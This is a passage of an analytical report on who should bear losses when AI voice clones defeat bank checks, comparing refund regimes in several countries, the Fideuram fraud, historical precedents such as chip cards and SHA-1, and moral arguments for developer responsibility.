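Britain has gone furthest towards refunding deceived customers. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse customers, up to £85,000 per claim, when criminals trick them into sending money by domestic bank transfer. The sending firm must normally refund the customer within five business days, and the receiving firm then reimburses it for half. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse the claim if the customer was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule also covers very small businesses and small charities.

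Under this rule, Ruth would probably get back nearly all of her $20,000. The rule covers only domestic payments, so she would get nothing under it if she had sent the money abroad. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that firms returned about £112 million in the first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases.

The European Union's current rules require a bank to refund unauthorised payments. The bank can deduct up to €50, or more if the customer was grossly negligent or fraudulent. The rules generally don't cover a customer who was tricked into authorising a payment. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will apply only after a transition period. It will require a bank to refund a customer who paid because a fraudster posed as the bank, provided the customer tells the bank and the police.

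Under the new rules, Ruth would have a claim if the cloned voice belonged to an employee of her bank, but generally not if it belonged to her son. This distinction is hard to justify by how careful she was, since most people know their son's voice far better than a bank clerk's. It makes more sense as a way to make banks protect their own names and phone numbers. An online platform may also have to repay the bank if it failed to remove fraudulent content that someone had reported.

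Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets the order in which parties are liable for a loss. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time payment alerts, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm didn't, for example because it failed to filter text messages with known malicious links, the telecoms firm pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

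The idea is attractive because each firm knows what it has to do. But the framework covers only phishing, where a fake website or similar digital trick leads to an unauthorised payment. It excludes payments the customer made herself and cases where she gave her details to a criminal over the phone. Neither call in Ruth's case qualifies. If the clone had fooled the bank, other guidelines would govern her claim.

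Australia's parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law requires firms in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and the government chose banks, telecoms firms and some digital platforms as the first candidates. A deceived customer gets no automatic refund and has to show that a firm failed to meet its obligations. A complaints body can divide the compensation among several firms. This could spread the loss more fairly than the British rule, but Ruth would have to find out what her bank, her phone company and perhaps a social media company had done internally to stop the scam, and she may wait much longer than five days.

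| Rules | The clone fools the bank | The clone fools the customer | Do telecoms firms, platforms or AI developers contribute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, consumer | Usually the bank, with gaps for phone orders and wires | Customer | No |
| US, business | Bank, unless it followed a commercially reasonable procedure in good faith | Customer | No |
| Britain | Bank, less up to £35 | Sending and receiving firms, half each, up to £85,000 | No |
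| EU, current rules | Bank, less up to €50 | Usually the customer | No |
| EU, new rules | Bank, less up to €50 | Bank if the caller posed as the bank, otherwise usually the customer | Platforms may have to, if they ignored a report |
| Singapore | Depends on separate guidelines | Customer | Telecoms firms, but only for certain phishing losses |
| Australia | Usually the bank, under an industry code | Any designated firm that broke its duties, otherwise the customer | Telecoms firms and platforms may have to |

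None of these rules makes the developer of a cloning tool pay, so a bank or customer seeking money from one would have to bring a separate legal claim. Governments added telecoms firms and platforms because criminals reach victims through text messages and advertisements. The same argument could apply to the companies whose tools produce the voice, but with more difficulty, because nobody may ever find out which model made the voice, whereas a bank can usually tell which phone network carried a call.

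### Fideuram's €95 million

Consumer rules don't help when criminals deceive the person who runs the bank. In February 2026 Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, sent about €95 million to foreign accounts on the instructions of its chairman, Paolo Molesini, who thought he was helping with an urgent, secret deal. Fideuram's officers had approved the payments, so the bank bore any losses it couldn't recover.

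According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows the account in the newspaper Corriere della Sera, the fraud began with a WhatsApp message from somebody posing as Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. A phone call followed, apparently from a senior lawyer whom Molesini knew personally, and then emails with the account details. Press reports often describe the case as an AI fraud, and Reuters' opening sentence describes criminals "using AI to impersonate senior executives", but the reported voice clone was of the lawyer, not Messina.

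*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) summarises a Milan court's order to seize some of the money. In its account, other deceptions played a large part in the fraud. The WhatsApp message came from a number that Molesini didn't recognise, but the tone was familiar. The fake lawyer sent a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney with forged signatures and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. Fideuram's head of finance also got a WhatsApp message, supposedly from the bank's own chief executive, telling him to expect a request from Molesini. When the request arrived, it seemed to confirm the message.

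The evidence for a cloned voice comes mainly from Corriere's reconstruction and two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. A clone is plausible because Molesini knew the lawyer, and a human mimic would have had trouble imitating a familiar voice convincingly. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) adds that Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds on banks, of about €24 million and €2 million, in which voice cloning was also central. But the criminals might have succeeded at Fideuram without AI. The clone was one of at least four things that made the story convincing, and someone could have produced the other three with a phone and a word processor.

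The accounts also differ about the money. Reuters reports about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. il Giornale reports €59 million recovered and €36 million missing. Williams reports that, of €95.18 million, Fideuram got back €42.565 million from Hong Kong and another €13.1 million is frozen in Portugal, which leaves about €39.5 million missing. By Williams' figures, more than half of the money went first to Portuguese companies, but Reuters describes the transfers as mainly to China and Hong Kong.

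The two accounts also differ on who noticed the problem. Reuters credits Fideuram with quickly detecting irregularities. Williams says Banco BPI, the Portuguese bank that received the first payments, reported them to Fideuram as suspicious on 25 February, two days after the first message. The accounts may both be true, but if Banco BPI noticed first, that supports the British decision to make receiving banks share the cost, because they can see things the sender can't, such as a little-known company suddenly receiving millions.

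### Do refunds make customers careless?

Opponents of reimbursement worry that customers who expect a refund will stop checking whom they are paying. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

Suppose Ruth gets the call from her "son", and hanging up to ring his usual number would cut her chance of losing $20,000 by ten percentage points. If she bears the whole loss, ringing him is worth $2,000 to her on average. If she bears only the first $100, it is worth $10, which is 200 times less but still enough to justify a two-minute phone call. She would also want to avoid weeks of worry and an argument with the bank about gross negligence. If she doesn't ring, fear for her son is probably the reason, rather than any knowledge of the refund rules.

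Refunds might matter more when being careful means giving something up, such as a bargain from an unknown seller. Refunds also give dishonest people a reason to falsely claim they were deceived, and banks have to investigate such claims.

Britain has the most useful data, because it introduced compulsory refunds on a known date. According to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, cases in which customers were tricked into sending money fell by about 8% between the first half of 2024, before the rule applied, and the first half of 2025. The amount lost rose by about 12%, to £257 million, so the average loss rose by about 22%.

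The number of cases fell, which is good evidence that refunds did not make large numbers of people careless. The rise in losses is less reassuring, though investment scams accounted for much of it, and a few large frauds can change the total a lot. The comparison can't rule out a small effect. British banks had been refunding many victims under a voluntary code since 2019, so some customers may already have expected refunds. The new rule also gave banks a reason to block more payments, which could hide an increase in carelessness.

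American banks also object on grounds of cost. In the New York case, Citibank argues that if Regulation E covered online wires, banks would probably set strict limits, raise fees or stop offering them, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). That could happen even if customers stayed as careful as before. These changes would hurt people who need to send a large sum quickly, for instance to buy a house. But a limit or an overnight delay on payments to new recipients is one of the better defences against a cloned voice, because it gives Ruth time to speak to her real son.

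Moral hazard applies to banks as well. Suppose cloned voices trick 500 of a bank's customers a year into sending $20,000 each, and an overnight delay would prevent the entire $10 million loss at a cost of $6 million. If the customers bear the losses, the bank has no financial reason to introduce the delay, apart from its reputation. If the bank bears them, the delay saves it $4 million overall. Under Britain's equal split between sending and receiving banks, the delay would save the bank only $5 million in refunds and leave it $1 million worse off, even though it prevents more in losses than it costs. The receiving banks would bear the other $5 million, and they may be able to stop some of the fraud more cheaply by closing criminals' accounts. But unless they do that or help pay for the delay, the sending bank may decide that refunding its half is cheaper than preventing the fraud.

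## What happened when earlier technology defeated older checks?

When cash machines were new, American and British banks unintentionally tested whether a bank takes more care if it bears the losses.

### Cash machines and the burden of proof

A cash machine accepts a card and a PIN as proof that the customer is there. If somebody else withdrew the money, the customer had little evidence beyond her own word, while the bank had a computer record that someone had used the right card and PIN.

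A New York customer named Judd sued Citibank over $800 withdrawn from her account in February and March 1980. Her employer wrote that she had been at work both times, and she testified that she had never lent her card or written down her PIN. The branch manager replied that nobody else could have known the number, though he admitted that the cash machines sometimes malfunctioned. In *Judd v. Citibank*, Judge Marmarellis (1980) asked "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine?" He held that a credible witness could outweigh the bank's printout, and Judd won.

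In *Ognibene v. Citibank*, a 1981 ruling that Counsel Stack reproduces, the customer had plainly made a mistake by letting a stranger use his card in the adjacent cash machine, and the stranger took money from his account. The court applied the new federal statute, which required the bank to prove that the customer had authorised the withdrawals. He recovered his money, according to *Porter v. Citibank, N.A.* (1984), a decision of the Civil Court of the City of New York.

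British customers had a much harder time. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 paper on bank security, Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson describes banks telling people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), he writes that 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds as a result.

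In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. Pressure from a lawsuit drove the official figure up to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who used a machine weekly for 50 years would experience an error.

Denying every claim also damaged the banks' own security. Staff could steal from customers with little fear of discovery, and without central records of complaints, managers could not see patterns of fraud. Some banks made elementary mistakes, such as printing full account numbers on receipts, so a thief who had watched a customer type her PIN could get her account number from her receipt. American banks had to refund most disputed withdrawals, and Anderson argues that this encouraged them to invest in cameras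 and encryption. False claims by customers cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

Anderson worked as an expert for the British customers and did not have comparable fraud rates for the two countries, so his paper does not prove that the burden of proof caused the difference. He also says the federal rules followed Judd's case, but Congress had passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act two years before it. Still, the banks repeatedly revised their own error rate, which is good evidence that they had not looked very hard while customers were paying. British regulations did not put the burden of proof on banks until 2009.

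The case for putting the burden on the bank is easy to extend to voice checks, because the bank still holds the call recording and chose the software. It does not apply to the developer of a cloning tool, who has no access to the bank's calls, whereas Citibank could inspect its own machines and records.

### Chip cards moved the loss, and some of the fraud

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who reads the stripe once can copy the data onto a blank card. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each purchase. Copying one code does not help a thief with the next purchase.

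Britain moved to chip cards in the mid-2000s, but American banks and shops each had a reason to wait for the other. A chip card is no safer in a shop that can only read stripes, and a chip reader does nothing for a card without a chip. The card networks broke the deadlock by changing who paid. Visa announced its plan in August 2011, and from 1 October 2015 the main networks applied this rule to counterfeit cards used in American shops:

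| | Shop can read chips | Shop can read only stripes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine card has a chip | Card's bank pays | Shop pays |
| Genuine card has only a stripe | Card's bank pays | Card's bank pays |

Strictly, the loss in the top right cell falls on the shop's bank, which normally passes it on to the shop. Before the change, the bank that issued the card usually paid in all four cases.

A shop then had to decide whether a chip reader was worth buying. If one costs $300, a jeweller who expects to lose $5,000 a year to counterfeit cards should buy it immediately, while a café that expects to lose $20 might reasonably wait. Petrol stations faced much larger bills because they had to upgrade their pumps, and the card networks postponed the stations' deadline from October 2017 to October 2020 and then to April 2021.

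Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had switched to chips was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That overstates the national improvement, since criminals could take their copied cards to shops that had not switched. The Federal Reserve's payments study gives a broader picture of the first year:

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
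| Remote, mostly online | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Total | $7.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

In-person fraud fell by about a fifth and remote fraud rose by about a third. A chip cannot protect a purchase in which the buyer only types the card number. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because online shopping was growing. Even if every dollar of fraud that disappeared from shops had moved online, it would account for only about two-thirds of the rise. But the change clearly did not eliminate card fraud overall, and online merchants usually bear the cost of remote fraud.

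Something similar is likely to happen when banks drop voiceprints. Criminals with voice-cloning tools can switch from calling the bank to deceiving its customers, who in the United States usually bear the resulting loss.

The card networks could impose their rule because banks and shops had to accept it to take card payments, and because chips had already worked in other countries for years. No comparable contract connects a bank with the developer of an open-weight voice model. The rule also worked by comparing two parties' versions of the same technology, and the "weaker technology" is harder to identify when one party runs a call centre and the other publishes a speech generator.

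### Banknotes and the makers of copying tools

Central banks got help from the companies whose products made forgery easier. A banknote's design helps people check whether a piece of paper is money, not who is holding it, but it failed in the same way as other checks when colour copiers and scanners made good imitations cheap. According to the US Secret Service, computers and printers produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes it found in 1995 and about 40% in 2002.

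The central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, had expected the problem. They set up a study group on copiers and scanners in the early 1990s, according to Currency News. One response was to redesign the notes. The American $100 note of 1996 had a watermark and a number printed in ink that changed colour when the note was tilted. A copier records the ink from one angle, so the number on a copy stays the same colour.

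The central banks also tried to stop the copying itself. They authorised work on a detection system in May 2000 and announced the system in March 2004. The Bank for International Settlements (2004) said then that several leading hardware and software manufacturers had adopted it voluntarily. A copier or program with the detector stops and alerts the user when it finds a digital watermark in a note's artwork.

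Adobe had already put the detector into Photoshop CS in October 2003. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the central banks gave manufacturers the code for free and that the Federal Reserve had approached the industry for help. A spokeswoman declined to say how many companies were using it, citing confidentiality agreements. Customers might reasonably have worried about what else the secret code did. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says the code does not track users and that independent tests confirmed this.

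The arrangement has lasted. The group now has 36 members, according to *About CBCDG*, and its contract for the watermark runs until the end of 2029. A US government report in 2006 estimated that about one dollar note in 10,000 was counterfeit. Nobody can say how much the detector helped, because the notes changed during the same period and police continued to arrest forgers. People could also keep using old software without the detector.

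Neither toolmakers nor central banks compensated anyone for fake notes. A café owner who accepts a fake $50 note loses $50. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group acknowledges that the people and businesses who receive counterfeits suffer the most harm.

Governments could try the same approach with passports by adding a mark that image generators would recognise and refuse to reproduce. Like other refusals, this would stop casual forgers but not a site like OnlyFake or someone running an open-weight model. In 2004, by contrast, the central banks could reach much of the market through a fairly small number of companies.

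Voices are an even worse fit. A central bank designs its notes and can put a hidden mark on every one. Nobody issues a person's voice, so it has no mark for a cloning tool to detect, and a bank cannot redesign its customers' voices.

### Retiring a check by timetable

A check is easier to replace when somebody notices its weakness before criminals can use it. Cryptographers have replaced checks this way several times, though not always quickly.

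SHA-1 is a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Browsers used it to check the identities of websites. A trusted company, called a certificate authority, signed the hash of a digital certificate that stated who owned the site. A forger who could make two certificates with the same hash could get the harmless one signed, then copy the signature onto a false one that named, say, a bank.

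Finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. That was still too many for an ordinary criminal, but it showed that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended.

NIST told US federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Most websites, which did not have to follow NIST, dropped SHA-1 because browser makers set their own deadlines. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 website certificates from 2017, and Google soon began showing warnings in Chrome. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates at the start of 2016.

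In February 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This took about 2^63 computations, some 130,000 times fewer than the 2^80 originally expected. Chrome was already rejecting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities by then. The change had come just in time, twelve years after the first serious warning. In 2016, after the deadline, Mozilla had let the payment company Worldpay buy a few more SHA-1 certificates because thousands of its old card terminals could not use the replacement. NIST has set the end of 2030 as the date for retiring SHA-1 from its remaining uses.

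The next deadline concerns quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough one could break the methods that most websites use to sign certificates and exchange keys. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In a draft that November, it proposed discouraging the weaker of the vulnerable methods after 2030 and prohibiting all of them after 2035. Organisations therefore had replacements and a proposed timetable before anyone had publicly demonstrated a quantum computer that could break the existing methods.

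Both timetables depended on a measurable weakness. The number of steps an attack needed fell from 2^80 to 2^69 and then to 2^63, so engineers could estimate when it would become affordable. Nobody can give a similar figure for voice cloning, because a clone's chance of passing depends on the tool used, and a better tool could appear next month.

Voice checks also have no equivalent of the web browser, which can reject a website's certificate. When Chrome does this, visitors complain to the site's owner the same day, but a bank can accept voiceprints for years without any other company's permission.

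#### Codes sent by phone

NIST has a less strict rule for checks that are weakening but that people still need. It calls these checks restricted authenticators. The only one at present is a code sent over the telephone network by text message or voice call. A criminal can intercept the code by persuading the phone company to transfer the customer's number to his own phone.

A NIST draft in 2016 proposed phasing out text-message codes, but the final guidelines in 2017 restricted them instead. In the current version, Temoshok and colleagues explain that some government services for the public still need them. They also recognise that the user may bear some of the risk without understanding it or being able to control it. An organisation that issues sign-in credentials and accepts phone codes must therefore

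- offer users at least one unrestricted alternative that is strong enough for the service,
- tell them about the risks of phone codes and about the alternatives,
- deal with the additional risks in its risk assessment, and
- write a plan for moving people to another method in case NIST stops accepting phone codes.

The relying party must decide how much risk is acceptable. If it judges the risk too high for anyone affected, it must use another method.

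This would be a sensible model for a bank that is not ready to drop voiceprints. A customer with poor eyesight may find a phone call much easier than an app, and she would be better off with a warning and a choice than with a sudden ban. But the rule has no deadline, and government services can still use text-message codes ten years after NIST first proposed phasing them out. The rule also puts no duty on whoever makes the attack easier and offers defrauded users no money. NIST has already gone further with voice comparison, prohibiting it for federal sign-ins.

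### Suing Kia and Hyundai for other people's thefts

Between 2011 and 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold 25 car models in the United States without an engine immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless it detects the right key. In 2015, only 26% of American Hyundais and Kias had one, compared with 96% of other makers' cars, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai, Kia to spend millions fixing anti-theft technology*. Santiago (2026) reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* that the companies fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada.

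In late 2020, teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos showing how to steal some Kia and Hyundai cars. A thief broke a window, pulled off the plastic cover under the steering column and turned the ignition with a USB connector, often in less than a minute. Thefts rose sharply in 2021. The Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc* (2025) describes cities' allegations of crashes, injured pedestrians and drive-by shootings involving stolen cars.

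The carmakers handed out steering-wheel locks and offered a software update, but some of the cars could not install it. The Illinois Attorney General says the states alleged that thieves could easily bypass the update.

Owners, insurers, cities and states all pursued the carmakers, with different results.

Hyundai and Kia settled a class action by owners in 2023 without admitting liability. *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the deal on 8 January 2026, and values it at $145 million. The carmakers' lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, put it at over $275 million in *Unanimous Ninth Circuit Win in "Kia Boyz" Class Action* (2026), presumably because they include the value of the free software update. Two objectors had argued that the deal shortchanged owners whose cars had not been stolen.

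In December 2025, Oregon's attorney general and 35 others reached a settlement that requires immobilisers in all future Hyundais and Kias sold in the United States, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Settlement* (2025). Owners of affected cars can have a zinc-reinforced protector fitted around the ignition for free. The carmakers estimated that these repairs could cost more than $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). They also agreed to pay $4.5 million to vehicle owners and $4.5 million towards the states' investigations, according to Daily Journal's *Kia, Hyundai agree to $9M multistate settlement over theft technology* (2025). Most of the settlement's value is therefore in the repairs, which owners could start arranging in early 2026, more than five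 years after the first videos.

Several hundred insurers want the carmakers to repay more than $1 billion in theft claims. In November 2023 Judge James Selna let their lawsuits continue, rejecting the argument that the insurers had already collected premiums for taking on this risk, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023). On 14 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived claims by about 200 insurers against the Korean parent companies. Santiago notes that the lower court still has to decide one part of the test for whether it can hear those claims.

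In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit let negligence claims against Kia and Hyundai by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities' Negligence Claims* (2025). A judge dismissed five other cities' claims that year, but *Hyundai and Kia Theft Lawsuits Aren't Over* reports that they could revise and refile them. By September 2026 Kansas City had approved its part of a nationwide settlement with the carmakers. It planned to spend the money, an undisclosed amount, on violence prevention, according to Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (2026).

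The settlements left the most useful legal question unanswered. The Ninth Circuit had asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed cities a duty of reasonable care in designing their cars, even though thieves did the direct harm. The New York Court of Appeals accepted the question in September 2025 in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, sided with the carmakers in a brief by Shapiro, Burrus and Ketcham (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also urged the court not to create a duty solely because crime was foreseeable. The Chamber lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026.

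One earlier New York decision supported the carmakers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the same court ruled that gun makers owed no duty to the relatives of people killed with handguns. It worried about the large number of possible claimants and the long chain from the factory to the shooting. It also observed that the guns were not defective: "if anything, the problem is that they work too well." The Ninth Circuit thought the cars might be different, because the cities were complaining about a missing part that could have prevented the thefts. One of its three judges, Bridget Bade, would have ended the negligence claims because a federal standard already governed theft protection in cars.

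The Kia and Hyundai example, which people sometimes cite to show that a technology company can be liable for strangers' crimes, is a weaker precedent for AI developers than it looks because the carmakers sold the weak lock. Their closest counterpart is a vendor that sells a voice check without adequate protection against clones, or a bank that keeps using one after its competitors have moved to something better. A cloning tool is more like the USB connector or the instructional video that thieves used. If it produces a convincing voice, it works as intended, and a court that followed *Hamilton* might say that it works too well rather than that it is defective.

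The case is more useful as a warning about delay. Other countries had made immobilisers compulsory, and a similar American rule in 2010 would have protected these cars before anyone posted a video, without five years of litigation. The insurers' claims alone total about twice what the carmakers estimated the ignition repair would cost.

### Who warned, who replaced and who paid?

In these cases, the makers of the copying tools did not pay for the losses. Copier and software companies helped to protect banknotes at the request of central banks, which gave them the means to do so. The carmakers did pay, but for a weakness in their own product.

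| Precedent | Warn | Replace | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash machines | Customers complained, and British banks mostly dismissed them | Banks, with more reason to act where they bore the loss | American banks, unless they could prove the customer was responsible; in Britain, often the customer |
| Chip cards | Card networks, four years ahead | Banks issued new cards and shops bought readers | The shop if only the card had a chip, otherwise the card's bank |
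| Banknotes | Central banks studied the threat from the early 1990s | Central banks redesigned notes; toolmakers added a free detector | Whoever was left holding the fake |
| SHA-1 | Researchers in 2005, then NIST and browser makers | Certificate authorities, software makers and website owners | No compensation scheme |
| Quantum-vulnerable cryptography | Researchers from 1994; NIST proposed dates in 2024 | NIST chose new methods; each organisation has to install them | No compensation scheme |
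| Codes sent by phone | The organisation that issues the credentials must tell its users | The same organisation must offer an alternative and plan a move | NIST's rule does not cover compensation |
| Kia and Hyundai | Thieves' videos exposed the weakness; notices of the ignition repair came five years later | The carmakers, under pressure from lawsuits | The carmakers in part; insurers are still suing for their share |

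## Why might a developer owe anything?

The makers of copiers and scanners did not pay for fake banknotes, so anyone who thinks AI developers owe something for a defeated check has to explain why. Expert opinion offers some support for that view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. An Australian bank funded the study, and banks stand to gain if developers take the blame, but the bank had no influence on the results.

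A bigger problem is that the researchers defined responsibility as a combination of being able to reduce a risk, being obliged to, and being in a position where inaction lets the harm happen. Two experts could give developers the same rating for different reasons, and the reason affects what a developer owes. A developer that is merely well placed to help might owe some engineering work, while one that is to blame might owe money.

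Five arguments are worth keeping apart. Each combines a claim about the developer with a moral principle.

| Ground | Claim about the developer | Principle | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution | Its tool helped to cause the loss | Whoever helps to cause a loss should help to put it right | It owes a share of the repair |
| Profit | It earns money from an activity that harms others | Whoever takes the gains should also bear the costs | It owes a share of the loss, up to its gains |
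| Foresight | It could foresee the fraud and left out a reasonable precaution | Whoever neglects such a precaution is partly to blame | It owes amends for its fault |
| Capacity | It can help more than anyone else can | Whoever is best able to help has a special duty to do so | It owes help, even if blameless |
| Cheapest avoidance | It can prevent the loss at the lowest cost | The law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply | It should bear the loss |

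The first four resemble links that the political philosopher David Miller uses to decide who has remedial responsibility, the duty to put a bad situation right. Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that Miller designed his theory for nations that might owe help to people elsewhere and offered "no algorithm" for weighing the links against each other. The fifth comes from the economic analysis of law.

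### The criminal chose to commit the fraud

A party that helped cause damage can owe repairs even if it is not to blame. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, imagines a polluter who has no reason to think the waste he pours into a river is harmful. Once the damage comes to light, he has to clean it up or compensate the victims. Miller allows exceptions, for example if the causal link is very indirect, or if the process that produced the waste also greatly benefited the wider community.

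But unlike waste, which flows downstream by itself, a cloned voice leads to theft only if a criminal decides to use it. Whether that decision breaks the chain of causation in law is a separate question. Morally, it makes the criminal the main culprit, but others may still share the blame.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson studies the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he criticises the official inquiry into the 11 September 2001 attacks for refusing to judge individual officials. That criticism makes sense only if officials can be partly responsible for an attack that terrorists freely chose to carry out.

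But those officials had a duty to prevent attacks, and whether a developer has a similar duty is disputed. Thompson says an oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the rig workers, yet still count as one of its most important causes if he neglected his duty. So contributing to a harm does little to single out a developer unless the developer also failed to take some precaution.

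Miller's version does not require fault, but it depends on how directly the developer is linked to the harm. A service that copies a named person's voice is linked much more directly to the fraud than a chatbot that helped the criminal write his script.

It may also be impossible to find out which tool he used. *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry, 2005) considers people who accept that they should repair harm they contributed to, but don't know whether or how much they contributed. Developers could share the cost according to how widely people use their tools, but then a company with good safeguards would pay for frauds committed with a careless rival's product. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, doubts more generally that contributors to a collective harm must always cover its costs.

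### "Someone else would have released it"

A developer can also argue that holding its tool back would have changed nothing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that "some bad actor" would release voice cloning even if OpenAI did not (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*). He was explaining why OpenAI's restraint would not protect banks, but a company that released such a tool could use the same prediction as an excuse.

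Arms exporters have long defended sales by arguing that the buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* quotes Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, defending the sale of tear gas that Hong Kong's police had used on protesters in 2014. Hammond said the police could have bought it from the United States.

Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one party, it works for all. Suppose three companies are each ready to publish the same cloning tool. Whichever publishes first can truthfully say that the other two would have done it, so under this excuse nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have required it had nobody else done enough to produce that outcome. He was writing about officials within organisations, but the reasoning applies just as well to competing companies.

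Christensen adds that the excuse is often false. Buyers usually choose a weapons supplier because it is cheaper or better, and an extra seller can drive down prices and so let a violent government buy more weapons. A seller should therefore presume that a sale will make a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. It isn't enough to find out afterwards that the sale made none. The same presumption seems fair for cloning tools, because a cheaper or more convincing clone can make fraud profitable where it was not before.

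Another of Miller's examples further weakens the excuse. Ten travellers load their bags onto one camel, which collapses under the ninth traveller's bags. The first traveller's bags did no harm by themselves, but he shares the responsibility because he could predict that the others would add theirs. Miller thinks that early emitters of greenhouse gases were different because they knew little about the danger or about what later generations would do. Today's developers are more like the travellers. A company that says its rivals are about to release similar tools has admitted that it expects others to add to the strain on these checks.

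The excuse that someone else would have released the same capability is truer for some checks than for others. CAPTCHA-solving services sold human labour long before chatbots could read picture puzzles, and anyone can already download a program that clones voices. Identifying anonymous writers is different, at least for now, because Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of conference reviews about ten times as often as the open-weight model in the same test. A developer with a capability that nobody else offers can only predict that rivals will catch up. If they catch up in a year, the developer has brought the harm forward by a year.

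The excuse is therefore a poor defence for a release that did harm. But other tools do affect how much fraud a safeguard can prevent, and a developer can hardly be at fault for leaving out a precaution that would have achieved nothing.

### Profit, and the patient who lost her voice

In Miller's simplest case of a duty based on benefit, a man has a painting that his grandfather stole. He should return it to the owner's heir, even though he did nothing wrong himself. Miller points out that the argument depends on the original taking being wrong, and would fail if the grandfather had taken the painting because its owner refused to pay him a debt of similar value.

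A fee from a criminal is a little like the painting, unlike a fee from an audiobook narrator. But if a criminal pays the developer 73 cents for a clone and uses it to take $20,000 from Ruth, the bank customer in the earlier examples, this argument supports the developer giving her only the 73 cents.

Miller makes a broader argument, that people who claim the benefits of their nation's economic development should also accept responsibility for the damage it did to others. By the same reasoning, all of a company's profits from voice cloning, including the narrator's fee, could go towards the losses.

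The company can answer that its technology also helps people. A patient who is losing her speech can record her voice and later use a clone of it to talk to her family. Miller thinks this kind of wider benefit can cancel a duty to repair. That benefit is a good reason to let companies sell voice cloning, but a weaker reason to leave Ruth with the loss, because she gets none of it. Unlike the criminal, the patient needs a copy of her own voice, so a company could serve her and still ask for proof that the speaker has agreed.

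If the company asks for that proof by having the speaker read out a new sentence, it will shut out a patient who has lost her speech and has only old recordings. A doctor could confirm her identity instead, but this would take staff time, and a company that cares only about the average customer may not bother.

### The bank knew too

A developer is to blame only if it knew, or should have known, that its action was harmful. This is easy to show for voice cloning, since a co-founder of the voice-cloning start-up Lyrebird raised the issue in 2017. Thompson argues that an executive need only have known that failures of the kind that occurred were probable, so a developer can be to blame without having predicted a particular theft. Thompson also argues that deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse, so a company can't avoid blame by choosing not to study how criminals might use its product.

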